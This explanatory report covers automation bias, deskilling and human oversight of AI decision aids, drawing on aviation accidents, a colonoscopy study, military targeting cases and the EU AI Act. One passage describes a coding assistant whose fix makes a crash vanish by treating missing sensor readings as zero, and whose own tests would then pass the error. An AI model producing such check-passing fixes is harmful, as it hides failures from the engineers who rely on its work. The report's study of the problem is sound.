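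Systems can share errors because they learned from similar data or because they use the same faulty input. In the filter example, three models could all have recommended a new filter, since all three would have received the same gauge reading of 0.8 bar. When two systems agree, the user should find out whether they relied on different evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the teams were most often misled when both of their AI systems gave the same wrong answer.

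### Checking AI-written code

Programmers can often check a recommendation more easily than technicians because they can run the suggested code, but they still have to decide what to test. Suppose a program averages the last ten minutes of temperature readings from a bearing and raises an alarm if the average is above 90°C. The sensor goes offline, and the program crashes because it has no readings to average. An engineer writes a test that reproduces the crash and asks a coding assistant for a fix.

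The assistant adds a line that sets the average to zero when there are no readings, and explains that this prevents the program from dividing by zero. The explanation is correct, the program stops crashing and the engineer's test passes, so a busy reviewer could easily approve the change.

The engineer instead asks what would happen if the fix were wrong. An average of 0°C is well below the alarm limit, so the program might now treat a bearing with a dead sensor as a cool one. The engineer spends about two minutes running the whole alarm program with an empty list of readings, and the program reports "normal". Before the change, a dead sensor stopped the program and somebody noticed, but now nobody would know that the bearing had no working alarm. The right response is to keep the test for missing readings but make the program report "no data" and alert the operator.

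Deciding first would also have worked here. Before asking for the fix, the engineer could have written down what the program should do when the sensor is offline, without writing any code. Alternatively, the engineer could have asked the assistant to list its assumptions, since "Treat missing readings as zero" is much easier to question in a short list than in a long program. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which splitting an AI's data analysis into editable steps and assumptions made it easier for users to check and correct the results.

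Other quick checks catch different errors. If the code depends on an unfamiliar software package, the programmer can look it up in the official registry, because a language model can generate a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist. If the code changes a database, the programmer can run it on a copy and count how many records it alters. If a change should affect 12 pumps but alters 4,000 records, the code is wrong.

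Programmers also ask assistants to write the tests, which can then repeat an error in the code. If the assistant assumed that missing readings count as zero when it wrote a fix, it may write a test that expects zero, and the test will pass. A second assistant that reads only the code may do the same. Programmers should therefore specify the expected result for important cases, such as an alert to the operator when a sensor is offline, and let the assistant write the test code.

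## Keeping the skill to work without the tool

The engineer who rejected the assistant's fix tested an empty list of readings because they knew how a bearing alarm should behave when its sensor goes offline. Users who doubt a recommendation need enough skill to form their own judgement, but a tool that does the work for them every day takes away the practice that maintains this skill.

Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave operators to monitor the system and take over when it can't handle a situation. Suppose a technician used to diagnose 200 faulty pumps a year, 190 of them routine and ten puzzling. If an aid now handles the routine ones, the technician still gets the ten hardest cases but has lost 95% of the practice.

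Bainbridge argued that operators' manual control skills fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing back and forth. A veteran who has only watched the automation for years may now control the plant like a beginner. If the readings start to swing after operators take over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their last adjustment was wrong.

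Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so operators who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises will understand and remember little of it. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant, which someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to build. Those who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

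Watching the automation is no easier. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operators do, then asks the operators to check those decisions. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates one consequence, that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or looking for. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this because, as Bainbridge noted, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

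Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators in a plant with frequent alarms practise as part of their normal work, but those in a plant that almost never needs them get practice only if somebody arranges it. The same applies to decision aids. Bainbridge expected operators who follow a computer's advice to get no practice in thinking and to react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves.

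The paper is mostly an argument, and it gives no measure of how fast operators lose their skills. It also makes an exception for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. The automation can shut these down when something goes wrong, so nobody needs to stay ready to take over.

### Two accidents

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, so they face Bainbridge's problem on nearly every flight. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose sharply. The aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it, and they never made the inputs that could have recovered the aircraft.

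Investigators found that the two copilots had no training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. They recommended regular exercises in recognising and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. They also identified causes that such training would not remove. For example, the cockpit did not clearly show that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the stall warning was designed to stop if the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even if the aircraft was still stalled.

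The second accident happened in good weather. On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214 was approaching San Francisco too high. The pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which normally controls engine power, to a mode that no longer maintained airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. At about 200 feet they realized they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

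In *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concludes that the accident happened because the crew managed the descent poorly, accidentally lost automatic speed control, did not monitor airspeed adequately and were late in deciding to abandon the landing. It lists fatigue, the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not explained well enough, among the contributing factors.

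The investigations of these accidents provide stronger evidence that the pilots had never properly learned certain skills than that they had lost them. The Air France copilots might not have benefited from more of the hand-flying they already did, because take-offs and landings give no practice in handling an aircraft at cruising altitude.

In a *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to provide more manual flying, both in training and on ordinary flights. It also asked for better training of Boeing 777 pilots in the autothrottle's modes. US airline pilots must now practise several situations like those in the two accidents, including stall recovery, flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, and manually flown approaches.

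### The FAA's 2022 circular

The broadest American guidance on these skills is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), advisory circular AC 120-123, which the FAA still lists as active. Its advice to airlines and training centres is not binding, but US rules require airlines to teach the subjects it covers. Its history goes back to a 1996 FAA report on how crews managed automation, which predates the two accidents. A joint group of regulators, industry and researchers updated that report in 2013, and an advisory committee began issuing recommendations in 2015. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that the FAA was still concerned about "vulnerabilities" in how crews managed automation when it was preparing the circular.

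Flightpath management means planning and controlling where the aircraft goes and how much energy it has, and making sure both are right. The FAA makes this every pilot's highest priority at all times, whether or not the autopilot is on. Each pilot must know the current and intended flightpath and be fully capable of flying it by hand. The FAA warns that a policy that covers only how to use automation can shift responsibility from the pilots to the machine.

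**Manual flying** includes mental skills as well as handling the controls. A pilot has to judge height, speed and distance, plan the descent and talk to air traffic control while flying. The FAA therefore advises airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, with different combinations of automation switched off. The captain should decide when this is sensible, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated evidence supports them.

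Training should also include surprises, because pilots can pass a familiar exercise through rehearsal without having much skill outside it. One suggested exercise is a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the usual guidance. A simulated failure should continue until the aircraft has landed, because a pilot who completes the first emergency steps correctly may still struggle with the rest of the flight.

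**Managing automated systems** means knowing what each system is doing, what it will do next and how to respond if it does something else. The Asiana crew lacked this knowledge when the autothrottle changed mode. Pilots also need to catch their own data-entry errors. The FAA cites an industry report in which pilots missed 44% of a sample of errors in entering data or using the automation.

To catch such errors, the circular recommends "reasonableness checks", in which pilots compare a figure with a rule of thumb. If the flight computer gives an implausible take-off speed while the aircraft is at the gate, they have time to compare several sources. If a descent calculation looks wrong just before the descent begins, a simpler and more cautious plan may be better.

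**Pilot monitoring** is a defined job in which one pilot monitors the flightpath and supports the other, who flies the aircraft or supervises the autopilot. Both should "mentally fly" the aircraft by predicting what it will do and comparing the prediction with the instruments. They should check the mode display after every change to the autopilot's settings and after any distraction. Airlines should also remove duties that interfere with monitoring. One airline dropped its rule requiring a passenger announcement as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet after realising that the crew was likely to be busy then with new altitudes and radio frequencies.

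The monitoring pilot intervenes in stages, first reporting the deviation, then suggesting a correction, and taking control if the other pilot does not respond in time. Under a "two-challenge rule", for instance, the monitoring pilot can take control after two unanswered warnings. This gives a junior pilot a procedure for challenging a captain and permission to use it.

The pilot flying must also decide whether to override the automation, and the circular's examples call for different responses:

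| What happens | What the pilot does |
|---|---|
| The aircraft starts turning left when the pilot expected a right turn, while the nose and engine power rise | Disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies by hand |
| The automatic navigation does not hold the intended vertical path | Switches to a simpler autopilot mode, such as a set rate of climb or descent |
| A wind-shear warning sounds and the automation switches to escape guidance | Does not interfere |

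The third case matters as much as the first because pilots who always took over when surprised would sometimes override automation that was saving them. The FAA also advises against ranking automation in rigid levels. Pilots can switch individual features on and off, so they should learn which combination suits the situation.

### Whether the training works

The FAA bases its advice on analyses of accidents, incidents and flight data. These analyses are good evidence that some pilots have weak manual skills, but they cannot show that the recommended training improves those skills. To test that, an airline could train some crews several months before others and give both groups the same unfamiliar failure in a simulator. Scores on standard check flights would be less informative because pilots may have rehearsed them, as the FAA warns.

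The problem extends beyond the United States. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, found many pilots too reliant on automation and weak at basic hand-flying. The group blamed a lack of training and guidance to match advances in cockpit technology.

Regulators also disagree about how to prepare pilots for failures they have never practised. Competency-based training observes pilots across many situations to assess general abilities, such as managing workload or flying by hand. ICAO supports it, and Boeing argues that a pilot who manages workload well during an electrical failure should be able to do the same during an unfamiliar failure. According to FlightGlobal's *FAA to study ‘competency-based’ pilot training methods*, the FAA planned to study it further in 2026. The FAA supports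 the principles but has not fully endorsed the method, and has warned that changing its current system could cause unintended harm.

### When doctors worked without their AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured more directly what can happen when users of an AI tool have to work without it. Their study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

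The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before and after AI was introduced. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres.

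But this was an observational study, and the AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Alternating AI days with non-AI days makes it easier to compare those days with each other, but it does not make the second period comparable with the first.

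The results with the AI switched on add to these doubts. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had the tool, though after adjustment that difference could be due to chance. If the AI helps doctors, as earlier trials found, lost skill alone could explain the drop only if it was large enough to cancel out that benefit within a few months. A change in patients or workload could have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

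Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to the AI, but the same argument makes rapid skill loss from the AI less likely. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, citing an experiment in which people examining mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Data on how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the instrument might have helped to distinguish inattention from lost skill, but the study had none.

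The distinction affects training because doctors who have stopped looking carefully need a reason to look, while doctors who can no longer recognise an adenoma need practice with examples. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work under both conditions in a random order. There is also evidence against deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy.

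### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

All 19 doctors had completed their training before they used the AI, so the Polish study cannot show what happens to people who learn a job with such a tool from the start. Bainbridge raised this problem in 1983, when former manual operators were supervising the new automated plants. The plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

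A senior programmer who has spent ten years finding bugs by hand may become slow at it after two years with an AI assistant, but a few weeks of practice might be enough to recover. A junior programmer who has always pasted error messages into an assistant may never have learned to trace a fault from its symptom to its cause, in which case a refresher course would be useless.

The second problem is also harder to notice. The senior programmer may remember when a task took an hour, and the company can compare old and new results. The junior has no earlier record, and their finished work is weak evidence of their skill because the assistant may have done the difficult part. A manager could test both programmers by having them diagnose a known bug without AI and explain its cause. The manager should judge the junior's result against what the job requires.

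Learners can also pick up a tool's mistakes. In the cell-diagnosis experiments by Vicente and Matute, people who had used a biased AI without a warning kept making the same kind of error after the researchers switched it off. A trainee technician whose aid confuses loose sensors with worn bearings could learn to confuse them too, and would then be unable to catch the error.

This is a reason to teach the basic task before introducing the aid, as the Berlin researchers did when they gave students four hours of manual fault-finding. A software team might have new engineers diagnose a set of old bugs alone, compare their explanations with the actual causes, and only then use an assistant on similar ones. The team would lose some output while the engineers learned. It could still allow the assistant for some tasks, because an engineer can judge most code without remembering the exact spelling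 of every command. The skills worth protecting are those users need to notice a wrong answer, find a better one or take over safely.

### Ways to keep in practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that isn't practical, practise on a simulator. Employers have several other options, with different costs.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost or weakness |
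|---|---|---|
| Live work without the tool | Practises the whole job under real conditions | Mistakes have real consequences |
| Live cases judged before seeing the advice | Practises diagnosis while the tool remains available | Takes time, and users may make less effort because they know advice is coming |
| Past cases with known answers | Gives safe practice and prompt feedback | Somebody must collect and verify the cases |
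| Simulator sessions | Allow practice of rare and dangerous events | Equipment, instructors and time away from work |
| Rotation between jobs | Gives everyone some hands-on work | Handovers, and more people to train for each job |

Live practice is expensive when the tool is much better than its users. In the earlier pump example, the aid was right in 90% of cases and the technician in 75%. If the technician diagnosed 50 pumps a year without the aid, we would expect seven or eight more mistakes. Even if each mistake cost only $5,000, as much as a needless shutdown, the practice would cost about $37,500 a year. If the technician instead recorded a diagnosis for each of those pumps and then looked at the aid's answer before acting, the practice would mainly take time, about 17 hours a year at 20 minutes a pump.

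Practising on past cases avoids the risk altogether and is especially easy to arrange in software. A team can restore a program to the version that contained an old bug, switch off the assistant and ask an engineer to find the fault. The engineer learns the true cause immediately afterwards. Some of the bugs should be new to the engineer, who may otherwise only remember the answer.

According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and pictures of a control panel are enough for teaching operators to recognise faults from steady readings. If they have to spot a change over time, the simulation must show the readings changing. Training fast physical reactions requires a realistic and therefore costly simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general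 strategies rather than specific responses.

Rotation works only if people do the relevant task when their turn comes. Long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest, and the FAA warns that some of these pilots may get little chance to fly. It advises airlines to give them regular time at the controls. In a control room, a staffing plan could also easily overlook the time operators need to catch up after a swap. If they need 15 to 30 minutes to understand the state of the plant, frequent swaps will mean that people are often running it before they have caught up.

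How much practice people need probably depends on the skill. An employer can start by giving staff a short test every few months and schedule more practice if results decline. Staged failures of the tool, discussed earlier, instead train people to notice an error while the tool is still giving advice.

### What aviation has that other workplaces lack

An airline can train a pilot for engine failure in a realistic simulator and repeat the exercise if it goes badly. Few maintenance departments have a simulator of their own machinery, and a software company's next serious failure may involve a combination of systems that nobody has tested. Working through past cases can partly make up for this, but it usually leaves out the time pressure and the colleagues asking for updates.

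Airline pilots also need licences and must pass recurrent checks to keep flying, so an airline can't cancel the practice whenever it is busy. Programmers and plant technicians often have no such requirement. Their managers have to set aside time for practice and may be tempted to take it back when a deadline approaches. Without regular tests, nobody may notice that a worker has lost the skill until the tool is unavailable or badly wrong.

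Pilots also have the advantage of working in a two-person crew. One is assigned to monitor, and both know the intended flightpath, so they share a standard for deciding that something is wrong. A technician working alone has no partner to monitor the work, and an engineer reviewing an AI-written design may lack a precise standard because several designs could be acceptable.

Much of pilots' manual training also concerns taking over from automation that has disconnected or is visibly flying the wrong path. But when a decision aid gives a wrong diagnosis, there is usually no signal that the user should take over. Practice without the tool gives people the skill to produce a better answer, but they still have to recognise when they need one. The Berlin students had just learned to diagnose faults by hand, yet some accepted the false diagnosis.

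## Authority, time and legal duties

A technician who can diagnose pumps by hand may still approve a recommendation they suspect is wrong, because twenty more are waiting or because the last colleague who overrode the aid spent a week explaining why. More training would not solve either problem, because only the employer can change the workload and the rules.

Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that when time is short and managers set productivity targets, relying on the system becomes rational for the person reviewing its output. The article is about government offices and gives no figures, but its argument fits the model by Huang and colleagues described earlier, in which workers check less than their employer would like because the two bear different shares of the effort and the losses.

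### Minutes per case

Infor.pl's *Pracownik musi kontrolować AI. Sam przycisk „zatwierdź” może nie wystarczyć*, a Polish guide for employers, describes a reviewer who receives hundreds of results a day, has a few seconds for each and is held accountable mainly for speed. An employer can do a short calculation to see whether its staff have time to check results.

Suppose a control-room operator gets 120 recommendations in a shift and, after other duties, has four hours to review them, or two minutes each. Reading a recommendation takes half a minute, and checking it takes another six minutes.

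checks possible = (minutes available − minutes spent reading) ÷ minutes per check = (240 − 60) ÷ 6 = 30

The operator can therefore check a quarter of the recommendations. Checking all of them would take 13 hours. If the aid is wrong 5% of the time, six of the 120 recommendations are wrong. The table shows how many of those six the operator would catch on average.

| Arrangement | Checks per shift | Wrong recommendations caught, out of six |
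|---|---|---|
| Operator picks cases at random, and each check catches 80% of errors | 30 | 1.2 |
| Same, but training makes every check perfect | 30 | 1.5 |
| Operator checks a risky quarter that contains four of the six errors | 30 | 3.2 |
| Two operators share the work and pick cases at random | 70 | 2.8 |
| Two operators check the risky quarter first, then others at random | 70 | 3.9 |

With these figures, knowing the aid's failure patterns helps slightly more than adding a second operator, and perfecting the check helps very little. But even two well-trained operators would miss about two of the six errors. The calculation also leaves out the time that overrides take. If each override requires a 30-minute written justification, the operator loses the time for five checks.

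An employer that can't afford more staff could let the aid act alone where mistakes do little harm, which would leave the operator fewer cases to review. That would be better than having someone approve 120 recommendations and recording them all as reviewed when some weren't properly checked.

### Penalties and permission

Employers can discourage overrides without forbidding them. Infor.pl's examples are demanding several pages of justification for each override, counting overrides against the employee's results, and having supervisors question every disagreement with the system.

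In the earlier pump example, suppose the aid recommends keeping the pump running, and the technician thinks there is a 60% chance that this is wrong. Accepting the advice would cost the plant $24,000 on average, and overriding it would cost $2,000. But if the company reprimands people for needless shutdowns and blames the software when a pump seizes, the technician has a 40% chance of a reprimand after overriding the advice and none after accepting it. Accepting is therefore the safest choice for the technician, however good their judgement.

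The right to object is also little use if an objection takes effect too late. If an operator needs a manager's approval to stop a compressor, and approval takes 40 minutes, the operator can't prevent a failure 20 minutes away. The two-challenge rule in aviation, described earlier, solves a similar problem by letting the monitoring pilot take control after two unanswered warnings. A plant could let operators stop certain machines first and explain afterwards, at least where a needless stop costs much less than a breakdown.

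### Patriot and AEGIS

How people use a technology can depend heavily on their organisation, as two similar American air-defence systems show. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify them as friendly or hostile. Crews can decide whether to fire, or let the system fire automatically and intervene only to stop it.

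| | Patriot (Army) | AEGIS (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favour decisions by the crew |
| Staffing and training | Critics said that training relied on rote drills rather than judgement | Several qualified sailors work on identifying a contact, and a 1991 manual warns that identification equipment may malfunction |
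| Fatal error | In 2003, Patriot units misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died | In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people |

Patriot crews had reason to trust the system because it had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War and a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed the decision to fire after it had misidentified the target. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's doctrine and training, together with Patriot's past success, had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. The crews had the formal authority to refuse, but too little practice in using it.

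The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite error, overriding a correct identification, so the Navy's preference for human judgement did not remove the risk either. The 1991 manual also told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the right identification signal. An organisation can teach people to doubt the equipment and still leave them with a dangerous default when they are in a hurry.

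The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar automation very differently, but it can't show which approach is safer, because the Army and Navy face different threats and the comparison rests on a handful of accidents. The manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. For a plant, the lesson is to look at the defaults and drills as well as the written policy. If operators practise only accepting alarms quickly, a sentence in the handbook about their right to refuse will probably make little difference.

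### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, a missile strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. When the article appeared in September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

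Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the newspaper that several failures had contributed. Military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although it operated openly as a school and satellite images had shown the changes for years. The government wanted a very large first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Maven, a planning system made by Palantir, cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. The officials said some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag out-of-date information, though it was not clear why. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

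The role of AI is in dispute. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials say the classification was already wrong when it went into Maven with the other target data. The Los Angeles Times reported on 21 September that the Pentagon had not released its findings, although the officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months.

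Without those findings, nobody outside the investigation can tell how much the software, the old records or the rush contributed. If the officials are right, training staff to operate Maven would not have been enough. Staff also needed to know that the system would not check the age of its data, and somebody needed the time and the duty to look at a recent image.

### Who takes the blame

A company can make an employee responsible for a decision without giving them much control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how, when a system set up this way fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant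 and the crash of Air France flight 447.

A reviewer with two minutes per case is clearly at risk of becoming a crumple zone. If wrong advice gets through, the record will include a qualified person's approval, but probably not the other 119 recommendations that person had to handle that day.

The British Post Office scandal was an extreme case of people taking the blame for a machine's errors, although it did not involve AI. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The Post Office found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the system was wrong.

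Elish's argument rests on case studies, which can show that blame shifts in this way but not how often. Blame doesn't always shift like this. The investigators of flight 447 criticised the cockpit displays and the stall warning as well as the pilots' actions. Kahn and colleagues observe that, after crashes involving self-driving features, people often blame the software even when the driver misused it.

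Holding users accountable can reduce automation bias, as it did among the students in the flight-simulation experiment described earlier. The moral crumple zone is therefore not a sufficient reason to stop holding them accountable.

The effect is less reliable among professionals. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, but the researchers made this comparison afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots may also have felt responsible already, so the experiment could add little. In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, telling people that they were responsible also did not reliably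 make them check more.

These findings are compatible with Elish's argument because the students knew beforehand that they would have to explain their performance, and they had accurate gauges to check. Blaming an operator for an error they had no time to find can't improve a decision already made, and it may teach their colleagues to protect themselves instead of the plant. None of these experiments compared how accountable people performed with and without enough time to check.

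What people are held accountable for also affects whether they accept or challenge a recommendation. A reviewer whose monthly report counts only closed cases is accountable for speed. If a plant punishes technicians only for accepting wrong advice, they may start shutting down healthy pumps to be safe. When advice to keep a pump running has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a shutdown costs the plant $4,975 on average, compared with $200 for accepting the advice. It would be fairer to examine a sample of acceptances as well as overrides, and to judge whether each decision was reasonable given what the user knew and the time they had.

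### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains duties on user training, oversight and authority, but most do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It weakened the general training duty and postponed the rules on high-risk systems.

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop or commission AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them at work. It covers providers that sell in the EU even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American company that sells a pump aid in Germany is a provider, and the German plant that uses it is a deployer.

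| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff | Since February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
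| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 originally required companies to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, taking account of their staff's knowledge and experience and the context in which they will use the system. Under the new text, companies need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators explained that the stricter duty did not suit every company and especially burdened smaller ones.

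Older advice may therefore be out of date. For example, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, quotes a warning that Article 4 requires personnel to have a sufficient level of AI literacy. A general course on AI would probably help a company meet the current duty, but the evidence discussed earlier gives little reason to think it would teach people to spot a particular tool's errors.

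Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of this tendency, understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The law therefore requires the product to allow overrides, but people can know about automation bias and still show it, as the students in Skitka's experiment did after their lesson on it.

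Article 26 comes closest to addressing these problems because it places duties on the employer. A plant that assigns someone to oversight without the power to reject a recommendation would not meet the requirement for "authority". "Support" could reasonably include enough time, though the article doesn't mention time or workload. Infor.pl reads the rules this way, arguing that a formal right to reject results may not be enough for someone with a few seconds per case.

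The Digital Omnibus changed the dates from which Articles 14 and 26 apply, but not their wording. The 2027 date covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and safety components in electricity supply. The 2028 date covers AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Many engineering decision aids will never count as high-risk. The amended Act's definition of a safety component excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. An aid that schedules bearing replacements to save money would probably fall outside the definition, as would most coding assistants.

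The rules will also exempt high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A private plant that installs a high-risk aid in 2027, before the rules start, might therefore use it for years without any duty under Article 26.

### Machinery and aviation

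The rules for machinery and aviation work differently and may leave a gap in the training of users. The European Union decided that most of the AI Act will not apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect a few other articles and the part of the Act that contains Article 14, so manufacturers will have to make oversight possible. But the Commission does not have to copy Article 26, which requires employers to choose competent, trained overseers with authority. General workplace-safety law will still apply.

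Similarly, when the EU makes new aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the same part of the Act into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began this work with proposal NPA 2025-07, which it listed on 10 November 2025 in *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and its summary does not mention user training.

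Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's proposal covers human factors as well as technical assurance. It applies to the first two of EASA's levels of AI. At Level 1, which includes most decision aids, AI helps people gather information, analyse it or make decisions. At Level 2, AI also makes some decisions or takes actions itself under human oversight.

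Specific duties to train pilots or maintenance staff would more naturally come in a second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026. According to Halldale, this proposal will link the general framework to existing aviation rules. It was not on EASA's public list at the end of May. EASA (2026) released a new version of its AI Concept Paper for comment until 12 August, but that paper is technical guidance, separate from the proposal.

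EASA has recognised the training problem. An outline of its guidance, in slides published by ICAO, includes "adapt the training to AI" and the "risk of de-skilling". An airline could use both as headings for a training plan, but it would still not know how many wrong recommendations a pilot should be able to catch.

### What "competence" leaves open

Neither Article 4 nor Article 26 sets a competence test, a pass mark or a minimum number of training hours. They don't specify how often staff should retrain, or whether they must retrain after an update changes the errors the tool makes. They also don't limit the number of cases per overseer. Some flexibility is sensible, since a recruiter and a grid operator need different skills. But without a measure of competence, two companies could train staff very differently for the same job and both describe them as competent.

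The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could fill some of the gaps. In the meantime, employers have to choose their own standard. Course certificates are easy to collect, but they show only that people attended or passed a quiz. Employers would get better evidence by observing whether staff accept right recommendations and catch wrong ones under their normal workload and with their usual power to stop the process.

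## Building a training programme and testing its graduates

Suppose a plant has 40 maintenance engineers and a pump-fault aid that has made 50 errors in 5,000 diagnoses, as in the earlier example of choosing failure patterns. The table sets out a training programme for the engineers, built around a two-day course. For each step, "experiment" means researchers have tested it, "practice" means another field already does something similar, and "judgement" means it is a reasonable guess.

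| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the decisions and their stakes | Engineers and managers put a cost on each kind of mistake | Judgement |
| 2. Obtain the error record | The supplier and the plant sort the aid's past errors by type of case | Practice |
| 3. Choose which failures to teach | The trainer picks two or three patterns and explains them in an hour | Experiment, with mixed results |
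| 4. Diagnose without the aid | Engineers work through 12 past faults in four hours | Practice |
| 5. Practise with right and wrong advice | Engineers judge 60 cases in six hours, with immediate feedback | Experiment for the method, judgement for the numbers |
| 6. Rehearse overriding | Engineers act out four disagreements with the aid in two hours | Practice |
| 7. Refresh | Engineers return for half a day after three months and after each update | Experiment for updates, judgement for the interval |

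### Preparing the course

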